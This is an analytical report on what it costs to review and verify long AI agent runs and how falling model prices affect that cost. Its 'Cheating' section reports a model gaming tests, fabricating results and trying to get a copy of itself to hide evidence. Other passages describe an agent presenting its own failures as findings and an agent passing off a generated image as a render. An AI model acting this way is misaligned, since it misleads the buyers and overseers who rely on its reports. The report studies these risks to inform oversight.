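Most of the experiments with larger budgets used tasks that a program could score, so checking whether an agent had succeeded cost almost nothing. Buyers of ordinary work rarely have such a program. A run of several days delivers a large result all at once, perhaps 30,000 lines of code or a long report, and someone has to check it before anyone relies on it. Whether long runs are worth paying for depends partly on what that person's time costs and how much of the checking AI can do.

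### Review and rework

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) calculates what a company saves when an expert reviews everything a model produces. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work. The tasks produce files such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design drawings.

In the simplest arrangement, the expert lets the model try once, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough. The expected cost is

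M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the price of the model's attempt, R is the cost of the review, w is the chance that the result is good enough and H is the cost of having the expert do the task.

Suppose an agent takes on a job that would take a specialist 40 hours, at a cost of $4,800. The run costs $150, and the specialist spends ten hours reviewing the result, which costs $1,200. If half the results have to be redone from scratch, that adds an average of $2,400 per job, for an expected total of $3,750. Making the run free would lower that total by only 4%. If the specialist could instead repair a bad result in eight hours, the total would fall by about half, to $1,830.

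The costs in GDPval's real data are further apart. On a public set of 220 tasks, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 at typical wages. Reviewing a result took 109 minutes and cost $86, while each GPT-5 attempt cost about 76 cents. The table shows how many times cheaper each approach was than using the professional.

| Model | Share of results rated better than the professional's | Model alone, no review | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
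|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than a professional before counting the cost of reviewing its work, but including that cost reduced the advantage to 1.18 times. GPT-4o cost almost nothing to run, but a company that kept retrying it until it succeeded would have nearly doubled its spending.

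Repeated tries cost (M + R)/w, the same as the cost per success. With either approach, the model is worth using only if w is above (M + R)/H, or 24% with these figures. Even a free model that never failed would be only 4.2 times cheaper than the professional, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each result. Today's models would do better than those in the table, but they can't save more than this unless the review gets shorter.

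Some of the calculation's assumptions count against the models. The review times come from graders who were comparing two or more versions of the work, so checking a single one may be quicker. The calculation also leaves out any review of the professional's work. It counts any result worse than the professional's as a failure, even if a client would have accepted it. When other experts looked again at GPT-5's losing results, they most often called them acceptable but weaker, and rated only about 29% bad or catastrophic. If only those needed redoing, the cost per task would fall to about $150, and the professional's is 2.4 times that.

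A company could also skip the review, but the experts rated about 3% of the losing results (nearly 2% of all tasks) as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or advised fraud. If a review would catch these mistakes, skipping it saves money only when such a mistake costs less than about $4,700. Patwardhan and colleagues left the cost of catastrophic mistakes out of their calculation.

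### What a machine can check

Formal proofs written in Lean take very little work to check, because a person only has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. Speed is also easy to measure. A claimed improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun can be rerun 40 times to test whether it is real. At about 85 seconds per run on eight chips, the reruns take just under an hour and cost only about $19 at $2.50 per chip-hour.

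The cost of checking can differ greatly between similar projects, as Anthropic's two cryptography results show. Each run cost about $100,000, but the checks on HAWK fitted into the project's 60 hours, while those on weakened AES took two researchers nearly a month. At $120 an hour, their time would be worth up to $38,000, less than half the price of the run. In GDPval, by contrast, the review cost over 100 times as much as GPT-5's attempt. Careful human review can therefore add proportionally less to the cost of a very expensive run than to that of a cheap one.

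Models also tend to be better at work that a machine can check. Reinforcement learning has driven much of their progress in mathematics and programming, where software can score each attempt. According to Newsroom America, it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Buyers of work that requires judgment therefore pay more for each check and need more checks for each success.

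### Code that passes its tests

Software falls between these extremes. Tests can show that a program gives the right output, but a company also needs code that its staff can read and change later. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), reviewers judged whether two large open-source projects could accept agents' code for 18 of their tasks without substantial extra work. The agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to maintain or lacked adequate tests or documentation.

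In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for three open-source projects, and most of these changes had passed the automatic tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

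Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the reported fault or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, a particular weakness of GPT-5. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human contributors can normally respond to comments, but the agents could not. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

Newer models still fall short on harder tests. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark designed to grade code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best of the results compared in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

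Automatic tests still save a lot of money by sparing the reviewer the worst results. If a person reviews only the runs that pass, then

cost per accepted result = (cost of a run / share that pass + cost of a review) / share of those that the reviewer accepts

In the earlier example, a specialist would charge $960 for the task and each review costs $200. If a run costs $30, half the runs pass the tests and the reviewer accepts half of those, an accepted result takes four runs and two reviews, for a total of $520. Without the tests, the reviewer would have to check all four runs, and the total would be $920, hardly less than the specialist's price. The formula assumes that tests never reject good work. That was nearly true in the maintainers' study, where the maintainers found good changes among the rejected ones for only one of 27 tasks.

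### Work that needs judgment

Much other work has no useful automatic test. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and graphic design. Human evaluators judge whether a client would find the result at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent did this on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

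These gains cut the cost of checking as well as the cost of failed runs. To find one acceptable project, a reviewer would have had to check 40 results in October 2025, six with Fable 5, and between two and three with Fable 5.2. Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per project, so an acceptable result cost at most about $950 before checking. With the same limit, Fable 5.2's score would lower that maximum to about $360.

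Checking such work can take effort. One project required a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had used an image generator to make it, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed both problems.

The index is somewhat encouraging for buyers of longer projects, because models did no worse, and perhaps slightly better, on projects that had taken professionals more time. But in GDPval, models compared best with professionals on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. The two benchmarks cover different work, so length may matter for some kinds of work but not others.

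*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work done by Epoch AI's staff, from designing graphics to planning research. The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of each task's requirements on average. The researchers counted this as failure because a person would still have to evaluate the work and fix each mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer who read only the conclusions could easily have believed it.

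The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center, which would be good enough for some buyers. The lack of any passing result is partly due to the test's design, since Epoch AI drops tasks once models can do them. For example, it removed a simple chart task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and it now partly automates that work.

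Kinniment and colleagues found the same weakness when METR's staff spent time reading evaluations designed by AI models and considered none of them useful.

Better models can also make the reviewer's job harder. The Decoder describes a test of 91 knowledge-work tasks in which weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, failures that are easy to spot. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would notice only by combining several sources. Fable 5 did best, fully solving 3% of the tasks at over $31 per task. That is more than $1,000 per complete solution, and a reviewer would have had to check about 33 results to find each one.

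### Briefing and supervising the agents

Somebody also has to tell the agents exactly what to do. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data, GPT-5 did worse. Workers in ordinary jobs often have to find such details themselves. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do the whole job.

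Supervising a run can cost much less. A person checked on Salesforce's ten-day project only once a day. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times in two weeks of research on the NanoGPT speedrun. If each intervention took ten minutes at $120 an hour, their time cost about $2,000, while the 14,000 chip-hours would have cost about $35,000. Preparation can take far longer than supervision. Carlini spent most of his time on the tests for the C compiler.

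### When good results are rare

An imperfect check does the most harm when few runs succeed. Suppose that a check accepts every good result but also lets through a share m of the bad ones. If a run succeeds with probability p, the share of accepted results that are bad is

m(1 − p) / (p + m(1 − p))

| Chance that a run succeeds | Accepted results that are bad, if the check misses 20% of failures | If it misses 1% |
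|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 1% |
| 10% | 64% | 8% |
| 1% | 95% | 50% |

A reviewer who catches four in five failures may be good enough for routine work when half the runs succeed. If only 1% of runs succeed, the same reviewer would approve about 20 bad results for every good one. The most ambitious runs, such as attempts on famous open problems, therefore need a nearly perfect check. Lean provides one for mathematical proofs, but a company that asks for a new business strategy has no equivalent.

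A buyer who pays for repeated runs until the reviewer approves a result will still get a bad result as often as the table shows.

### Cheating

Agents sometimes produce results that look right only because they have cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by doing something the task forbids. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

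The cheating prevented METR from measuring the model's 50% horizon robustly. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A buyer who didn't notice the cheating could believe that the model handled tasks about 24 times as long as it really did. OpenAI acknowledged in documentation quoted by R&D World that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

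METR believes the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat, so some cheating may be easy to prevent. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the bad behavior. It would worry more if a later model showed much less of this behavior, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

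To catch cheating, a reviewer may have to look at how an agent reached its result, but a long run produces too much text for anyone to read in full. Anthropic's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August produced 31 million tokens, or about 23 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 1,550 hours, or nine months of full-time work. At $120 an hour, that would cost $186,000, for a run that probably cost about $3,000. Anthropic didn't need anyone to read it all, because Lean could check the final proof regardless of how the agents had found it.

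Teams of agents may add to the risk, because agents could copy shortcuts from one another's work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents benefited from seeing one another's best ideas, and Lean checked the final proof. Without such a check, a shortcut could spread through the whole team.

### Letting AI do the checking

Optimists expect AI to take over most of the checking and supervision. An AI reviewer costs far less than an expert, and even a mediocre one could save money by screening results before a person sees them.

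The Center for AI Safety built such a reviewer for the Remote Labor Index, an agent that opens the files in professional software and decides whether a client would accept the work. It set the reviewer's strictness so that its acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3% on earlier models. On newer models the reviewer accepted far too many projects, approving 18.8% of Opus 4.8's and 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while people accepted 8.3% and 6.3%. More than half of the projects it approved were therefore not good enough. For Opus 4.8, the reviewer may have wrongly accepted only about 11% of the bad projects, but good ones were so rare that these errors still made up most of its approvals.

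The same AI reviewer could still be useful as a filter. Out of 100 projects by Opus 4.8, it would pass about 19 on to a person, who would accept up to eight of them. At best, the person would do between two and three reviews for each acceptable project, instead of twelve. The saving would be smaller if the AI reviewer also rejected some good work, and the published acceptance rates aren't enough to tell whether it did. The AI reviewer also ranked the models almost exactly as people did, so a company could use it to choose between models.

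Catching faults before delivery also helps. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them before finishing. It then did so on 97% of tasks, up from 15%, and the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its results beat the professional's 5 percentage points more often, which would save about $18 of rework on an average GDPval task. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety added a critic, a separate agent that sends work back until it accepts the result or the budget runs out. The Center says this improved the results because agents tend to overrate their own work.

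AI reviewers often share the weaknesses of the models they check. An agent that can't operate 3D software properly won't detect that another agent's 3D model is useless. Hong found that models ranked their own output above better work by people. In GDPval, though, OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so one person's opinion isn't a perfect check either.

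Optimists also hope to turn more work into something a machine can check exactly. Anthropic says its newest models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to rewrite it so that a computer can verify every step. If that becomes routine, mathematicians will no longer need to spend months checking a long argument by hand. Programmers can similarly write an exact specification of what a program must do and have a computer prove that the program meets it. But they still have to get the specification right, and for many jobs nobody can write a complete one. For example, a program can check a floor plan against the site's measurements, but not whether the client will like it.

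## Whether falling prices will make today's costliest runs affordable

Human checking gets cheaper slowly, because its cost depends on salaries, but the price of running a model of a given ability falls every year. The third dispute is over how fast that price falls. Brown expects each new release to make a hard result 10 to 100 times cheaper, whereas Ord first estimated a fourfold fall per year. Depending on the rate, a buyer who can't afford a run today could wait a few months or several years.

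### How fast the same result gets cheaper

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to run three tests at different dates. They took the number of tokens each model used from Epoch AI's records and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. The prices came from archived web pages dating from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

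log(price of the test) = a + b × (score) + c × (time in years)

where c measures how the price changes among models with the same score. If c is −1.6, using natural logarithms, the price falls about fivefold a year. The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Test | Yearly fall in price at the same score | 90% confidence interval | Data points |
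|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a five- to tenfold fall in price each year. A factor below 1 would mean the price had risen, so the software data are consistent with no fall. This is unfortunate because SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the three tests in which models work as agents.

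To estimate how much better algorithms contributed to the fall, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition keeps profit margins on these models low, so their prices should stay close to the cost of computing. Those prices fell about 4.6-fold a year, or about threefold after allowing for chips getting 30% cheaper each year. The threefold fall includes gains from better training data and from training small models to imitate large ones. Other models' prices fell faster, but some of that difference probably came from shrinking profit margins, which can't continue indefinitely.

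Epoch AI's estimate of thirteenfold a year is higher and covers a longer period. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the rate depends on the type of task (16- to 19-fold for mathematics, seven- to tenfold for games) and on how new the ability is. The price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. In one extreme case, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in under 18 months, from 30 cents a question with o3 to about 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna.

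Other methods give much slower rates of decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared prices across thousands of models, adjusting for quality, and found a fall of 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%. Zhu did not establish a decline in the price of a completed task, because models used more tokens as tokens got cheaper. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. In an earlier version, leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data moved the estimate by 0.49 log points, nearly as much as the whole decline in the later version.

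Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu's index tracks prices across the whole market. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, their estimated rates of price decline also dropped by nearly half. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, so most of the savings go to buyers who keep switching to newer ones.

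### Price changes in 2026

The best-documented price cuts of the year came on 30 July. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the series, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The mid-range Terra became 20% cheaper, but the price of Sol, the most capable, didn't change. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that cheap Chinese open-weight models were pressuring OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

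OpenAI attributed the price cuts to efficiency gains, some of which its own models had found. Sol rewrote low-level software that runs on the chips, which helped cut serving costs by 20%, and its experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. OpenAI said that Luna matched the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, which would be a 17-fold fall in a year. It also said that Luna did better than Anthropic's Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at nearly 99% lower cost. These comparisons come from the company selling the models, but they cover work by agents as well as short answers.

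In September the price of near-top performance fell too. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), a reading list for company founders, relays OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. It also lists Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, as about 75% cheaper to run than Haiku 4.5. A buyer planning a long run would need to know how closely Sol matches Astra after several thousand steps.

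A cheap model can match an expensive one on many tests and still be much worse at a skill that long runs require. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares Luna with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier at five times the price. Luna did better on 9 of 23 benchmarks and worse on 14. On a test of finding information in a very long text, it scored 41.3%, compared with 81.5% for GPT-5.5. After the July price cut, Luna cost one twenty-fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, but however low the price, an agent that overlooks half of its record may not finish a run of several days.

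### Why the best results keep getting more expensive

While the price of reaching a fixed score fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on each test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen at once. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

Today's costliest runs will therefore probably become much cheaper to repeat. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, work like the $100,000 attack on HAWK would cost $1,000 to $4,000 after two years, and the Navier–Stokes proof, at the $6.5 million list-price estimate, would cost $65,000 to $260,000. Next year's costliest runs may still cost more than today's, and in two years some company will probably be spending millions on a harder problem.

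### The delay between possible and practical

The table shows how long AI would take to match the human cost at different rates, using the earlier formula for Ord's growing lag.

| Yearly fall in price | First done at twice the human cost | At ten times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67-fold (Zhu's index) | 16 months | 54 months | 108 months |
| 3-fold (better algorithms alone) | 8 months | 25 months | 50 months |
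| 5-fold | 5 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| 10-fold | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI) | 3 months | 11 months | 22 months |

If AI first does a task at ten times the human cost, it would match that cost in 12 to 17 months at the rates of price decline Gundlach and colleagues consider typical. The wait could be shorter if the price of a new ability falls fastest at the start, as Roodman and Bye found. If the decline begins at 75-fold a year and slows steadily over two years to 4.7-fold a year, a tenfold gap closes in about seven months and a 100-fold gap in about 16.

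All of these figures depend on the assumption that prices for benchmark answers predict prices for runs of several days. Nobody has tested this, and there is reason to doubt it. Most of the benchmarks ask for a single answer, so they involve little of the repeated reading that accounts for most of the cost of a long run. Cached text is a large part of the cost of SWE-bench Verified, but Gundlach and colleagues had no historical prices for it and used current ones throughout. Their estimate therefore misses any savings from cheaper caching, and the cost of long runs may have fallen faster than it suggests.

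However, a small loss of accuracy per step can ruin a long run, even if it hardly shows on a short test. Epoch AI suspects that models below a certain size can't have strong general abilities as agents, however well a larger model is used to train them. If so, prices for long runs could stop falling before prices for short answers do.

The table also leaves out checking, which doesn't get cheaper when tokens do. Suppose a specialist does the eight-hour task for $960, while an AI run costs $9,600 at first, half the runs succeed and each check costs $200. The price of a run must fall 34-fold, to $280, before a success costs no more than the specialist, counting failed runs and checks. If prices fall fivefold a year, that takes 26 months instead of 17. If each check costs $480 or more, the agent never becomes cheaper than the specialist. Better success rates or AI that can do the checking would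 shorten the wait.

Current prices may also be below cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, the reader Nils H. Lehr pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in prices could be a subsidy to users. A company that had to start making a profit might cut its prices more slowly, or raise them.

### What heavy users already pay

OpenAI's staff show how much people use agents when they don't have to pay for them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in its research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the humans worked.

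The median researcher by use of agents used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The increase was very recent. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, puts the median at $14 a day in late March. Willison reads OpenAI's chart as showing about $150 in June and a steep rise from late July.

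At $120 an hour, a specialist costs $960 a day, so the median researcher's agents cost a little under two-thirds as much as a specialist. If a tenth of the researchers use at least $7,000 a day and another four-tenths use at least $600, the average is at least $940, even if everyone else uses nothing. Divided among 3.1 agent-workdays, that is at least $38 for each hour an agent runs, though an hour of running time isn't the same as an hour of human work.

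These figures show that a company with its own models finds a use for agents on a scale comparable to its salaries, but not that an ordinary buyer would get its money's worth. OpenAI pays less than list price, "researcher" includes managers and other support staff, and many of the agents were doing short jobs in parallel. OpenAI also warns that the overall pace of its research probably won't rise as fast as these measures.

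The agents also needed supervision. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the latest six months people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Even the heaviest users therefore mostly pay for work that somebody directs, so the total cost should include that person's time.

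### Demand, chips and electricity

Buyers might use so many tokens that prices fall more slowly, or rise. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites Google's statement in May that it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, seven times as many as a year before. It also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that agents will help raise token use 24-fold, to 120 quadrillion a month, by 2030.

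The supply of computing is growing more slowly than Google's token count. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms also reduce the computing each task needs. If a task needs a third as much each year as the year before, 2.5 times the computing power can do 7.5 times as much of the same work, roughly enough to match the growth in Google's token count. But if users ask for longer runs on larger models, demand will outgrow supply, and providers will have less reason to cut prices.

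Cheaper chips alone would take a long time to make costly runs affordable. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar improves by 49% a year, so a tenfold gap would take almost six years to close. Computing power per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Shortages can reverse some of these gains. *Memory Scarcity* cites a survey by Counterpoint, a market research firm, in which contract prices for the most common kind of memory chip rose by 80% to 90% in one quarter around the start of 2026.

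Electricity limits how quickly companies can add computing more than how cheap tokens can get. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion and its operating expenses at $0.9 billion a year, or $4.5 billion over five years. Even if all the operating expenses were for electricity, doubling the price of electricity would raise the total five-year cost by only about a tenth. But a gigawatt is enough to power about a million US homes, and a data center of that size takes about two years to build, so much of the computing available in 2028 depends on sites where work has already begun.

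The largest AI companies are competing for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI says the leading companies have been able to expand faster than world supply because others still use most of it. Once they hold a much larger share, they can grow only about as fast as total production, unless investment, already approaching $1 trillion a year, speeds up further.

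There is little sign that spare computing capacity will build up inside these companies. In August, OpenAI restricted experiments with its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips those experiments used for training fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

Limits on computing are much looser for cheap models. Stewart's upper estimate, in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. A company that needs a thousand agents for routine work is therefore unlikely to run short of computing, but one that wants 10,000 copies of the newest model for four days would compete for it with OpenAI's and Anthropic's own researchers.

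### How forecasters treat cost

Many forecasts leave out price. *The Customer Is the Builder* extends METR's trend to tasks that would take a person 2,000 hours (a working year). It warns that its dates are extrapolations and don't predict when AI will replace products. Its uncertainty bands cover only the variation between models.

How much ignoring cost distorts a forecast depends on the type of work. Gundlach and colleagues compared the progress of the best-scoring models with progress after adjusting for cost. The best scores improved 48% faster than the adjusted ones on GPQA Diamond, but only 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on the mathematics test. A forecast that ignores cost will be a little too optimistic if the gap for long software tasks is as small as on SWE-bench Verified, and far too optimistic if it is as large as on GPQA Diamond.

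If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from METR's 40-hour result in November 2026, they will reach 2,000 hours after about 20 months, in the summer of 2028. At Redwood's cost ratio of 3%, tasks of that length would be affordable as soon as they were possible. If they cost ten times as much as a person at first, they would become affordable between the summer and the end of 2029, assuming prices fall five- to tenfold a year. That delay of a year or so is no larger than the uncertainty about the horizon itself, because at METR's longer-term rate of doubling every 196 days, horizons wouldn't reach 2,000 hours until late 2029.

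Other forecasters build cost into the event they predict. The AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will be able to replace all the programmers at a leading AI company while using only a small share of the company's computing power. An AI that could do the work only at enormous expense wouldn't count. Including cost makes the forecast more useful to someone interested in practical effects, but also makes it depend on how fast running costs fall.

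*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how quickly AI might improve once it does much of the research itself. It treats doing the same tasks more cheaply separately from doing harder ones. Its estimate of efficiency progress gives half the weight to the fall in open-weight model prices measured by Gundlach and colleagues, about 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper chips. The 90% confidence interval for that rate is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold, so better algorithms alone could take anywhere from 14 months to more than five years to cut prices tenfold.
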